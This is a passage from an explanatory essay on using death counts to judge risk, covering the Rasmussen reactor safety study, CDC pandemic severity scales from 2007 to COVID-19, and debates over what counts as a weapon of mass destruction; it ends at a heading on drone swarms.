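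Counting cancer deaths changes the expected number of deaths even more. The team estimated 0.07 cancer deaths a year, again for about 30 years, so each year of running 100 reactors adds about 2 expected cancer deaths, compared with 0.003 early deaths. Averaged over the 200 million Americans of the time, that is roughly a 1 in 100 million chance per person of a fatal cancer, about 50 times the advertised 1 in 5 billion.

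Even so, two deaths a year is very few. The same study counted about 90 a year from hurricanes and 160 from lightning, so its own numbers support its broader conclusion that reactor risk was comparatively small. The team also noted that the worst accident would raise cancer deaths among the 10 million people exposed by only about 9 percent, probably too little to detect. That would make it hard to prove who was harmed, but the additional deaths would still occur.

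The 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, showed the same pattern. About 30 people died within months of the explosion, and in 2005 a forum of United Nations agencies and the affected governments projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths from the radiation.

### The Lewis review and the withdrawn summary

The notes under the early-death curves gave the uncertainty as a factor of five either way for probabilities and four for the number of deaths. Errors of that size could not have closed a 10,000-fold gap, so the stated uncertainty gave the summary's readers no reason to doubt the ranking. But many scientists doubted it, as did Congressman Morris Udall, whose letters led the NRC to appoint a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis.

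Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the 1975 study's core-melt probability was too high or too low, but were certain that the study understated its uncertainty. They blamed thin data, faulty statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause failures. They were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the study concluded.

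In 1975 a cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. Rasmussen's team estimated from that one event that fires might add about 20 percent to the core-melt probability, but kept its original judgment that fires hardly mattered.

The reviewers disagreed with others about which way the study erred. The regulatory staff who became part of the NRC had considered the 1974 draft generally too conservative, meaning that its accident probabilities were too high. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds, later argued that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. Since both an industry body and a critical review concluded that the study claimed too much precision, it very probably did. Harold Lewis said on the television program *Nuclear Reactors*,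 an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed too.

The team knew many component failure rates only to within a factor of 3 or 10 either way, and used a computer to carry those uncertainties through the trees. This method could account for errors in the estimated rates, but not for any failures the team had left out of the trees.

The reviewers criticized the executive summary most harshly, calling it "a poor description of the contents of the report". According to Wellock, the comparison with everyday risks began with James Ramey, a pronuclear member of the Atomic Energy Commission who saw its value for public relations. The 1975 press release went further than the summary, describing nuclear plants as 10,000 times less likely to produce "fatal accidents" than other human activities, although the original claim covered only accidents with many deaths.

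In January 1979 the NRC accepted the criticisms, withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary", and said it did not regard the estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. Stephen Lewis (1979), a lawyer for the NRC staff (not the physicist Lewis), sent the statement to the appeal board in a Kansas reactor licensing case, along with a staff survey of where regulators had used the study. The staff found that they had mentioned it often but that it had played a substantive part in only a few cases. In one, they had used the core-melt probability as a benchmark when proposing a safety goal for reactors that fail to shut down on command.

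The figures had a wider political use. During the study, the Atomic Energy Commission was leaving the worst accidents out of its environmental impact statements, arguing that they were too improbable to consider. When the Environmental Protection Agency pressed for evidence, the commission added a sentence promising that Rasmussen's study would address how probable these accidents were.

### Three Mile Island

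On March 28, 1979, about ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened and failed to close. The reactor lost cooling water, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency supply. Much of the core melted, but little radioactivity escaped.

Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Rasmussen's team had estimated that large ruptures caused about a tenth as many core melts as the leading causes, which included small leaks and routine shutdowns that went wrong. The team also found that human error contributed heavily to safety system failures, and its list of failures included a symbol for relief valves that open and do not reclose. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect these findings.

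The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island revived probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the general name for this kind of analysis. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history on the NRC's website, says "PRA was dead. For two months." The commissions that investigated the accident called for more of it, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important to licensing, new designs and inspection priorities. A later study, NUREG-1150, updated and extended Rasmussen's, and in 1989 the NRC appointed a committee of American and foreign experts to review it, which was the kind of scrutiny the 1975 study had lacked. Analysts have since applied PRA well beyond reactors, including to AI.

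Three Mile Island confirmed which causes deserved attention but not the figure of 1 in 20,000, because a single accident is compatible with a wide range of probabilities. Frank von Hippel, a member of the review group, had made a similar distinction in a footnote to its report, where he doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already established.

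### The prediction against the record

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five core-damage events in about 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. The events are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, which can count as one event or three because three reactors melted. That is one event per 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years, 4 to 10 times the predicted rate. At the predicted rate, fewer than one such event would be expected by then, and the chance of three or more would be about 1 to 4 percent. If EPRI's correction applies to core melts, it lowers the predicted rate and makes the mismatch far worse.

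This test is somewhat unfair to Rasmussen, whose team studied American water-cooled reactors and warned against extending the results beyond 100 plants or more than 5 to 10 years. Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a different design. In the United States, about 100 reactors running for some 45 years have had one core melt, against a predicted 0.2. If the estimate were right, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of at least one melt, so the American record is too short to show that it was wrong.

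Fukushima is harder to excuse because its reactors were boiling water reactors, one of the two types in the study. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid and the tsunami flooded most of its diesel generators, so the two sources of alternating current in the worked tree failed within an hour of each other. Rasmussen's team had judged tidal waves to be "negligible risks" because designers had to allow for the largest waves they could expect. The wave at Fukushima was much higher than the plant's designers had allowed for.

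*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of 174 nuclear accidents since 1946, attributes nearly 60 percent of all damage in dollars to Fukushima. A total compiled in 2010 would therefore have been less than half the total a year later. The study estimates a 50 percent chance of another accident at least as costly within 50 years.

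## The Pandemic Severity Index of 2007 and its replacement

In February 2007 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the Pandemic Severity Index in *Interim Pre-pandemic Planning Guidance* (2007). The index assumed that an influenza pandemic had already begun, and projected how many Americans would die so that local officials could decide how hard to fight it. It left out probability, which Rasmussen's team had tried to attach to every death toll. According to CIDRAP News' *HHS ties pandemic mitigation advice to severity* (2007), CDC director Julie Gerberding said planners had designed the index's five categories to mimic the hurricane categories Americans remembered from Hurricane Katrina.

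### Five categories from one ratio

The number of people an epidemic kills depends on its attack rate, the share of the population that falls ill, and its case-fatality ratio, the share of the ill who die:

deaths = population × attack rate × case-fatality ratio

The CDC fixed the attack rate at 30 percent and assumed that nobody did anything to slow the disease. The United States had about 300 million people in 2006, so 90 million would fall ill. If 0.1 percent of them died, the toll would be 90,000. If 2 percent died, it would be 1.8 million. The other limits follow in the same way.

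| Category | Case-fatality ratio | Projected US deaths | School closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.1% | under 90,000 | not generally advised |
| 2 | 0.1% to 0.5% | 90,000 to 450,000 | local choice, up to 4 weeks |
| 3 | 0.5% to 1% | 450,000 to 900,000 | local choice, up to 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1% to 2% | 900,000 to 1.8 million | up to 12 weeks |
| 5 | 2% or more | 1.8 million or more | up to 12 weeks |

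CDC officials placed the 1957 and 1968 pandemics in Category 2 and the 1918 pandemic in Category 5. As with anthrax, reports soon left out the conditions behind the figures. Patient Care Online's *CDC Rates Flu Pandemics on Killing Power, with Category Five the Worst* gave doctors the 90,000 and 1.8 million figures without mentioning the 30 percent attack rate.

The CDC advised sick people to stay home in every category. In Categories 4 and 5, it also advised their households to stay home, schools and childcare centers to close, and adults to avoid crowds and change how they worked. In Categories 2 and 3, it left those extra measures to local officials. A state or region would begin the measures for the pandemic's category once laboratories had confirmed a cluster of cases there and the virus was spreading between households.

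Putting a pandemic in the wrong category could be harmful. The CDC warned that when schools close, parents miss work and lose income, and some children lose their main meal. It also acknowledged that the benefit of combining school closures with other measures was a hypothesis that "remains unproven", though early studies of American cities in 1918 supported it.

Fixing the attack rate was a reasonable shortcut because past influenza pandemics have made roughly 15 to 40 percent of people ill, while their case-fatality ratios have varied about a hundredfold. The CDC gave a weaker reason, arguing that raising the case-fatality ratio increases deaths proportionally more than raising the attack rate does. In the formula, doubling either one doubles the deaths, so the case-fatality ratio matters more only because it varies more.

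The CDC also expected to know the ratio early, from the first small clusters of cases. The comparison with hurricanes fails here because a case-fatality ratio depends on who gets tested, who gets treated and how full the hospitals are, while a storm's wind speed doesn't depend on how many people take shelter.

### How the index failed in 2009

A new influenza virus, H1N1, appeared in two patients in California in April 2009. *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (Qualls, Levitt and colleagues, 2017) describes the CDC's response. By May 1 the agency knew of 141 confirmed American cases and one death, as well as deaths among healthy young adults in Mexico, and it advised communities with confirmed cases to consider closing schools. By May 5 it knew of 403 cases, but few patients had been hospitalized or had died, so it told schools that they did not need to close.

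The table shows what the index would have projected from the confirmed cases and deaths at three dates, and from epidemiologists' eventual estimate. The July counts come from *Assessing the severity of the novel influenza A/H1N1 pandemic* (2009) and the September counts from Lipsitch, in *The Severity of Pandemic H1N1 Influenza in the United States*. Each projection multiplies the ratio of deaths to cases by 90 million sick Americans.

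| Data | Deaths | Cases | Ratio | Category | Projected US deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, May 1 | 1 | 141 confirmed | 0.7% | 3 | 640,000 |
| World, July 10 | 429 | nearly 100,000 confirmed | 0.4% | 2 | 390,000 |
| World, September 11 | 3,205 | 209,000 confirmed | 1.5% | 4 | 1.4 million |
| US, final estimate | about 12,000 | 43 to 89 million ill | 0.02% | 1 | 18,000 |

The September ratio was further from the truth than the May ratio, even though it was based on more than a thousand times as many cases.

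The main reason is that health officials confirm only some cases, mostly the serious ones. Suppose a virus infects 100,000 people in a city, 60,000 of them feel ill, 2,000 test positive and 12 die. The deaths are 0.6 percent of confirmed cases, 0.02 percent of the ill and 0.012 percent of the infected. The first figure would put the outbreak in Category 3, and the other two would put it in Category 1. Lipsitch and colleagues therefore estimated deaths per person with symptoms. The July assessment described a ratio of about 0.5 percent as relatively mild, near the top of the range for ordinary influenza, although Category 3 on the index starts there.

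A second error pushes the ratio down, because people die some time after they fall ill. If cases double every week and deaths follow three weeks later, today's deaths come from people who fell ill when the epidemic was one-eighth its present size, so the ratio is eight times too low. In 2009 the missing mild cases mattered more. The ratio among confirmed American cases in the first weeks was 0.3 percent, about ten times too high, according to *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics* (Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2013).

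Even an exact case fatality ratio would not have shown how far the virus spread. The index would have put two epidemics in the same category if each killed 0.05 percent of the people who fell ill. But at that ratio, an epidemic that made 10 percent of Americans ill would kill about 15,000, while one that made 30 percent ill would kill about 46,000 and keep three times as many people home from work and school.

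The CDC corrected its advice within four days, only 12 days after detecting the virus. But the planners had chosen a single ratio because they thought it would be available in those first days. Some health departments struggled to explain the reversal, especially where schools had already closed. Vaccine purchases could not wait for better estimates. *Determinants of the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic in Europe* reports that when many countries were buying vaccine in June, the highest plausible fatality estimates were still close to those for the 1957 and 1968 pandemics. Better estimates came in late August, after the Southern Hemisphere's winter.

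### Two scales instead of one

Reed and colleagues, who worked at the CDC, proposed scoring a pandemic on two scales. Transmissibility runs from 1 to 5 and clinical severity from 1 to 7, and each score draws on several measures, so that one bad number matters less. The scores for 2009 were:

| Measure | Lowest score | Highest score | 2009 value | 2009 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Transmissibility (1 to 5)** | | | | |
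| Share of community falling ill | 10% or less | 25% or more | 20% | 3 |
| Share of a patient's household falling ill | 5% or less | 21% or more | 13% | 3 |
| People infected by each case when nobody is immune | 1.1 or fewer | 1.8 or more | 1.4 | 3 |
| Peak share of doctor visits for flu-like illness | 1% to 3% | 13% or more | 7% | 3 |
| **Clinical severity (1 to 7)** | | | | |
| Deaths among the ill | under 0.02% | over 1% | 0.02% | 2 |
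| Deaths among hospital patients | 3% or less | over 18% | 4.7% | 2 |

The 2009 pandemic therefore scores 3 for transmissibility and 2 for severity. On a chart of both scales, the 1918 pandemic is in the top right corner, and the 1957 and 1968 pandemics are closer to that of 2009. Hospitalization among the ill also scored 2, but the paper gives the value as 0.05 percent, which would score 1. Dividing 0.02 percent by 4.7 percent gives about 0.4 percent, so the paper's figure is probably a misprint for 0.5 percent.

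Scores on the two scales can be converted back into a death toll. If 20 percent of the 2010 U.S. population of 308.7 million fell ill, and 0.02 percent of those 61.7 million people died, the toll is about 12,350. This agrees with the estimate of roughly 12,000, but the agreement proves little because a case-fatality ratio is itself an estimate of deaths divided by an estimate of cases. The scores of 3 also understate the uncertainty. The estimated range of 43 to 89 million cases is 14 to 29 percent of the population, which would score anywhere from 2 to 5.

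For the first weeks, when data are poor, Reed and colleagues suggested only rating each scale low or high. They set the dividing line for the case-fatality ratio at 1 percent, ten times the midpoint they used for later data, to allow for mild cases that go uncounted. This might not have worked better on May 1, 2009. The 0.7 percent ratio is low, but they asked for the upper boundary of the estimate. If that means the top of a 95 percent confidence interval, one death in 141 cases gives about 4 percent, which is high. The other measures would have had to outweigh it for severity to be rated low.

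The CDC adopted the two scales as the Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework. Holloway, Rasmussen and colleagues, in *Updated Preparedness and Response Framework for Influenza Pandemics* (2014), announced that it replaced the index. Three years later Qualls and colleagues used it to build four planning scenarios, each with no measures to slow the disease:

| Scenario | Attack rate | Case-fatality ratio | Hospitalizations | Deaths | Historical example |
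|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild to moderate | 18% | 0.03% | 340,000 | 17,000 | 2009 |
| Moderate to severe | 22% | 0.05% | 550,000 | 35,000 | 1968 |
| Severe | 28% | 0.1% | 1.1 million | 86,000 | 1957 |
| Very severe to extreme | 30% | 1.5% | 7.5 million | 1.4 million | 1918 |

A pandemic that kills 86,000 Americans counts as severe under the new labels, but it would have fallen near the top of Category 1 in the old index, for which the CDC recommended only that sick people stay home. The scenarios also skip from 86,000 deaths to 1.4 million, which leaves out most of the range that Categories 2, 3 and 4 had covered.

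### Rating COVID-19 in early 2020

The framework was for influenza, but analysts applied it to the new coronavirus within weeks. A commentary on the website Think Global Health scored COVID-19 at 3 to 5 for transmissibility and 3 to 6 for severity, and concluded that the world faced a moderate or severe pandemic. It warned that the reported case-fatality ratio of 2 to 3 percent was probably too high. In its worst case, 10 percent of the world's people would be infected and 1 percent of those would die, or about 7.8 million people.

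Freitas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the severity of COVID-19*, used Chinese data on about 44,700 patients and found the disease comparable to the 1918 influenza. Their table shows how unstable the ratio was:

| When patients fell ill | Deaths | Cases | Ratio | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 31 | 15 | 104 | 14.4% | 7 |
| January 1 to 10 | 102 | 653 | 15.6% | 7 |
| January 11 to 20 | 310 | 5,417 | 5.7% | 7 |
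| January 21 to 31 | 494 | 26,468 | 1.9% | 7 |
| From February 1 | 102 | 12,030 | 0.8% | 6 |

The ratio fell by a factor of 18, but the score barely moved because any ratio above 1 percent scores a 7. This stability was partly useful because it kept a noisy number from swinging the assessment, but it also meant that the scale could not distinguish a disease that kills 2 percent of patients from one that kills 15 percent. Doctors were probably finding milder cases as testing spread, and some of the most recent patients had yet to die. Freitas and colleagues added that crowded hospitals can raise the ratio. Among Chinese health workers who fell ill in late January, it was 0.2 percent.

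Prevent Epidemics (2020) scored the severity of COVID-19 by age, using data through March 9. It projected a severe pandemic for people over 60 and possibly a mild one for children. The severity for healthy adults in between was still unclear.

The scores seem to have had little influence on what the US government planned. *COVID-19 (2019-nCoV): Containment & Mitigation Planning*, a draft slide deck from the Department of Health and Human Services dated February 12, 2020, proposes moving to community-wide measures when the virus has spread through more than three generations of transmission in several places, or when health departments can no longer keep up. It mentions severity only as a factor to consider when adjusting these triggers for a region. This is only one draft, but its planners assumed that severity would be hard to judge early on, which fits the lesson of 2009.

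Carter Mecher, a medical adviser at the Department of Veterans Affairs, shared a chart with other officials on February 25 that projected up to 1.7 million American deaths, according to American Oversight's *We Are Flying Blind*. The 2007 index would have put that toll near the top of Category 4. *Any Way You Cut It, This Is Going to Be Bad* (2020) quotes him telling colleagues who had mocked his calls to close schools, "Now I'm screaming, close the colleges and universities". By the end of March nearly every state had closed its schools. Many districts did not fully reopen for about a year, although the 2007 planners had considered closures of at most 12 weeks.

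### Excess deaths

Once a pandemic has been under way for some time, analysts can avoid the problem of confirmed cases by counting excess deaths, which are deaths from any cause minus the number expected in a normal year. If a country expects 100,000 deaths and records 112,000, the excess is 12,000, regardless of how many of the dead were tested.

Governments have reported about 7.1 million COVID-19 deaths worldwide, but estimates of the full toll, based mainly on excess deaths, range from 18.5 million to 35.2 million. The worst case from early 2020 is very close to the reported count, but the estimates are two to five times as high. It probably underestimated spread, since it assumed that 10 percent of the world's people would be infected, and more than 70 percent had been by the end of 2022.

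Excess deaths also have weaknesses as a measure, starting with their dependence on a forecast of expected deaths. If the country above should have expected 102,000 deaths instead of 100,000, its excess falls from 12,000 to 10,000. The measure can miss a small pandemic. About 2.4 million Americans died in 2009, and the 12,000 deaths from H1N1 were half a percent of that total. Excess deaths combine people killed by the virus, people who died because hospitals were full, and people who died because of lockdowns, then subtract anyone whom the lockdowns saved from a car crash or ordinary influenza. The figures also arrive too late to inform decisions such as whether to close schools.

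Historical death tolls based on such estimates can differ widely. Qualls and colleagues give about 70,000 American deaths for 1957 and 30,000 for 1968, while Prevent Epidemics gives 116,000 and 100,000. The sources probably cover different periods and use different methods. Anyone who describes a hypothetical epidemic, including a deliberate one aided by AI, as "another 1968" should state the death toll they have in mind.

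### What an equal death toll hides

Prevent Epidemics lists about 12,500 American deaths from the 2009 pandemic and 12,000 from the ordinary influenza season of 2011 to 2012. By casualty equivalence, the pandemic was comparable to a mild flu season, but its victims died at an average age of 43, compared with about 76 for seasonal influenza. An American of 43 can expect roughly 38 more years of life and one of 76 about 11, so 12,000 pandemic deaths account for roughly as many lost years of life as 41,000 seasonal influenza deaths. The true figure is somewhat lower because many victims were already ill. *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project* (2013) found the same pattern worldwide, with a death toll similar to that of seasonal influenza but many more years of life lost.

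Reed and colleagues could show some of this by scoring each age group separately:

| Age group in 2009 | Fell ill | Died, among the ill | Transmissibility score | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 26% | 0.005% | 5 | 1 |
| Over 65 | 15% | 0.18% | 2 | 4 |

An older person who caught the virus was 36 times as likely to die as a child who did, so a single score of 3 and 2 describes neither group.

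Deaths are also a poor guide to hospital demand. The 2017 scenarios range from 20 hospitalizations per death in the mildest to about 5 in the worst. In 2009 an estimated 86,000 American children were hospitalized, two to three times the usual number for an influenza season, though the pandemic's total death toll was unremarkable.

It is hard to tell from a death toll how much the response changed it. The projections in the 2007 index assumed no intervention, and the CDC published them to persuade communities to intervene. If a community closes its schools because of a projection and the closures work, the toll will be lower than projected. The low toll alone is then consistent with both a critic's claim that the closures were unnecessary and a defender's claim that they worked.

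Qualls and colleagues cite evidence that can help separate the two. Texas school districts that closed in 2009 had 45 to 72 percent less respiratory illness in households with school-age children than districts that stayed open, although the districts may have differed in other ways. In greater Mexico City, school closures and other measures cut transmission by an estimated 29 to 37 percent. A cut of that size would lower the number of people each case infects from 1.4, the American estimate for 2009, to between 0.9 and 1.0, and the epidemic would stop growing. Starting from 2.5, which was within the range of early estimates for COVID-19, the number would fall only to between 1.6 and 1.8, and the epidemic would continue to grow.

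This is a good reason to keep transmissibility separate from severity, apart from making the death toll more accurate. Officials can use severity to judge how much is at stake, and transmissibility to judge whether a given measure is likely to be enough. The old index combined an estimate of severity with a guess about transmissibility.

### The tools in 2026

The CDC has not replaced the Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework (PSAF) since the COVID-19 pandemic. As of June 2026, the CDC's web page on the framework still described it as the tool officials use once a new influenza virus is spreading steadily between people. The page compared the 1918 and 2009 pandemics but did not rate COVID-19.

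The World Health Organization (WHO) also built a new assessment after 2009, when countries had no common way to measure severity, as Singaporean researchers recount in *Implementing the World Health Organization Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment framework*. It scores transmissibility, the seriousness of the disease, and impact, including the strain on hospitals. Irish health officials adapted it for COVID-19, and *Establishing a COVID‐19 pandemic severity assessment surveillance system in Ireland* lists excess deaths among the possible measures of impact. Because impact is scored separately, a country can record that its hospitals are overwhelmed even when the virus is no deadlier than before.

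A bigger change came in 2024, when WHO's member states amended the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs how countries report and respond to outbreaks. The amendments, which took effect in September 2025, created a legal category called the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a disease must be spreading widely or be at high risk of doing so, threaten to exceed the capacity of health systems, and threaten substantial social and economic disruption. The definition does not include a death count or case-fatality ratio. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, so they do not bind it.

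## Weapons of mass destruction, and the proposal to add drone swarms

Like the treaty definition of a pandemic emergency, the United Nations definition of a weapon of mass destruction (WMD) contains no death count. The 1948 definition covers atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with characteristics "comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb or other weapons" on the list. Anyone who wants to add a weapon has to show that it is about as destructive as one already listed, and the easiest way to do that is to compare death tolls.

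### A definition that works by comparison

The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" goes back at least to November 1945, when the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for eliminating atomic weapons and others "adaptable to mass destruction". In *Farewell to WMD*, the security scholar Enemark (2011) argues for dropping the term and explains that the UN defined it only so that its commission on conventional armaments could say which weapons were outside its mandate. For the next four decades, officials almost always meant nuclear weapons when they used the phrase. Around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, they began to use it for chemical and biological weapons too.

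The comparison clause doesn't specify whether "destructive effect" means deaths, injuries or flattened buildings, or which listed weapon a new one has to match. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for a US Air Force research center, points out that ricin, a toxin, is best known for killing one man, the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov. Every handgun would qualify if a new weapon only had to match ricin, but most of the chemical weapons on the list would fail if the benchmark were the Hiroshima bomb.

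The clause also covers only weapons "developed in the future". Firebombs already existed in 1948, so it does not cover them, however many people they kill. American firebombs killed an estimated 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945, which is within the range of estimates for Hiroshima.

Iraq also used the comparison in February 1991. Its ambassador to the United Nations said that Iraq would not use chemical weapons unless its enemies used weapons of mass destruction first, but that if massive high-altitude bombing continued, Iraq could consider those bombs weapons of mass destruction. Conventional bombing would then have released Iraq from its promise.

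American officials have never settled on one definition of "weapon of mass destruction." Seth Carus, who surveyed the term's history, found more than 40 definitions, 20 of them used within the US government. Kallenborn sorts them into six groups, some based on the type of weapon and some on its effect. The table applies each group to the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, the 1995 truck bombing in Oklahoma City and a hypothetical drone attack.

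| A WMD is... | Sarin, 13 dead | Truck bomb, 168 dead | Explosive drones, 5,000 dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon | yes | no | no |
| one of those, or a radiological weapon | yes | no | no |
| any of those, or a high explosive | yes | yes | yes |
| any of the first four types, if it kills large numbers | probably not | no | no |
| any weapon that kills large numbers | probably not | depends on the number | yes |
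| any means of mass destruction or disruption | yes | probably | yes |

The third group would also cover a single hand grenade. US criminal law is nearly as broad. A court convicted Timothy McVeigh of using a weapon of mass destruction in Oklahoma City, and prosecutors have brought similar charges over pipe bombs. Richard Reid pleaded guilty to attempting to use one after he tried to set off a bomb in his shoe, an attack that killed nobody. A presidential order has since extended the label to fentanyl.

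### The gap between nuclear and chemical weapons

Critics mainly object that the label groups weapons of very different power. Enemark considers mass destruction an inherent property of nuclear weapons and a possible but unlikely result of biological ones. He calls any comparison between chemical and nuclear weapons "risible".

The record of the First World War supports him. Only 2 to 3 percent of the soldiers gassed on the Western Front died, and armies used an average of more than a ton of gas for each death. Panofsky, a physicist and former director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, concluded in his 1998 article *Dismantling the Concept of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'* that chemical weapons are less lethal than nuclear weapons of the same weight "by many orders of magnitude".

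That is true of the wartime record, but most of those soldiers had gas masks, and the gap is smaller for unprotected civilians. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a tonne of sarin in middling weather has a lethal area of 0.8 square kilometers, while a 1-megaton bomb, which weighs roughly a tonne, has a lethal area of 190 square kilometers. By that measure, the bomb is about 240 times as deadly.

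Mærli (2003), in *The Real Weapon of Mass Destruction*, a paper for the Norwegian Atlantic Committee, argued that only nuclear weapons deserve the name. He cited the same agency's estimate that a tonne of sarin would kill at most about 800 people in anything but ideal weather, which he considered well short of mass destruction. That estimate is probably an error, as noted earlier, and the agency's own figure for the lethal area implies 2,400 to 8,000 deaths. The worst chemical attack on a town, at Halabja in Iraq in 1988, killed up to 5,000 people. The critics are right to rank nuclear weapons above chemical ones, but most people would consider 8,000 deaths in a single attack mass killing.

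Part of the dispute arises because the critics count deaths while Kallenborn counts casualties. Gas caused 1.3 million casualties in the First World War but only about 90,000 deaths. Chemical weapons can therefore cause mass casualties without being very effective at killing. Panofsky suggested calling them "weapons of indiscriminate destruction" or "weapons of terror" instead.

### Counting deaths from sanctions

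In "Sanctions of Mass Destruction" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1999), Mueller and Mueller used a death count to attack the government's priorities. They added up the people killed at Hiroshima and Nagasaki (more than 100,000), by gas in the First World War (at most about 80,000), and by every later chemical, biological and ballistic missile attack, and got a total "well under 400,000". They compared this with United Nations estimates that the economic sanctions on Iraq, which were meant partly to stop it from building such weapons, were causing 90,000 extra deaths a year, including 40,000 among children under five. At that rate, the sanctions would have killed more than 400,000 people in under five years.

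The Muellers' total of 400,000 excludes the millions of people killed in Nazi gas chambers. Leaving them out makes sense in a count of weapons used in war, but including them would have reversed the comparison.

The estimates for Iraq have since been discredited, at least for children. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, showed that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated a large 1999 survey to make the sanctions look deadlier. The Muellers wrote shortly before that survey came out, but an earlier one had similar problems. Researchers used it in 1995 to suggest that sanctions had killed 567,000 children, but when interviewers went back to the same women, they could not confirm many of the deaths.

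Three surveys carried out after the 2003 invasion of Iraq put child mortality there in the late 1990s at about 40 deaths per 1,000 births, compared with 131 in the 1999 survey. The former British prime minister Tony Blair told an official inquiry that a rate of 130 meant roughly 90,000 child deaths a year. At that ratio, a rate of 40 means about 28,000 child deaths a year from all causes, which is fewer than the 40,000 extra deaths a year that the Muellers attributed to sanctions.

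Estimates of the toll still vary. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children*, a study of Iraqi children's health, cites one estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 excess child deaths for 1991 to 1998 and another of at most 68,000 for 1991 to 1996. The later surveys support the lower estimate. They do not test the figure of another 50,000 deaths a year among older Iraqis.

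The more general claim, that sanctions kill more people than these weapons do, has held up better than the Iraqi example. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) compares death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. It estimates that sanctions imposed by the United States or the European Union without the United Nations caused about 564,000 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021, with a range of 368,000 to 761,000. One such year would exceed the Muellers' total for all weapons of mass destruction in history. But the study found no detectable effect from United Nations sanctions, the kind imposed on Iraq. The estimate also depends on how well the statistical analysis separates the effects of sanctions from those of the crises that provoke them.

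Even if the figure is right, it compares a policy governments use often with weapons they rarely use. The Muellers' count is a good argument against imposing deadly sanctions to keep a country from making chemical weapons. It is much less informative about nuclear weapons, which the Muellers agreed deserve to be called weapons of mass destruction. One would expect a low death count since 1945 whether the effort to prevent nuclear war had worked or the danger had always been small.

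### What the label changes

The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty ban countries from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the ocean floor, but neither defines "weapons of mass destruction". Whether a new weapon counts as one therefore affects where a country may legally put it.

The label can also affect decisions about war. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials spoke of a single "WMD" threat. Many experts believed that Iraq had chemical weapons, but there was no evidence that it had nuclear ones. In 2004 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, concluded that treating these weapons as one threat had distorted the case for war. Enemark thinks that a more accurate description would have made the invasion harder to justify, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the war. The CIA's September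 2004 report on Iraq's weapons used a narrower definition, under which a single chemical or biological artillery round was too small to count as a WMD.

The most serious consequence may be for nuclear policy. The United States has agreed to give up chemical and biological weapons, so it can't answer a chemical attack in kind. It can respond with conventional forces or threaten to use nuclear weapons. In 1991 Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq that the United States would use "all possible means" if Iraq resorted to chemical or biological warfare, and many people took this as a nuclear threat. Later governments made similar statements:

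- In 2002 the United States reserved the right to respond to a WMD attack with "all of our options".
- In 2003 India explicitly threatened nuclear retaliation for chemical or biological attacks.
- In 2006 President Jacques Chirac said that France's response to such weapons might not be conventional.
- In 2010 the United States kept the nuclear option open against attackers that had nuclear weapons or were violating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

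Supporters of these threats argue that they deter attacks, and Iraq did not use chemical weapons in 1991. Panofsky doubted that this was strong evidence. Baker had also warned Iraq against setting fire to Kuwait's oil fields, which Iraq did anyway, and Saddam Hussein had good reason to fear a conventional response.

Enemark raised two further objections. A threat of retaliation works only if the victim knows whom to punish, and the US government took seven years to identify a suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters. The response could also be far out of proportion, and "WMD for WMD" sounds like an even exchange only because one label covers both weapons. Some biological agents rarely kill anyone, and even the Halabja attack killed at most about a fourteenth as many people as the lowest estimate for Hiroshima.

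Panofsky and Enemark also worried about how other governments would interpret the threats. If a chemical attack can justify a nuclear response, chemical weapons start to look like a poor country's nuclear deterrent. In 2004 President Bashar al-Assad said that Syria would give up its chemical and biological capability only if Israel gave up its nuclear weapons. That trade is very lopsided given what each weapon can do, but it sounds fair if both are simply WMD. Mærli feared that treating the three types alike would make leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons.

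### The case for adding drone swarms

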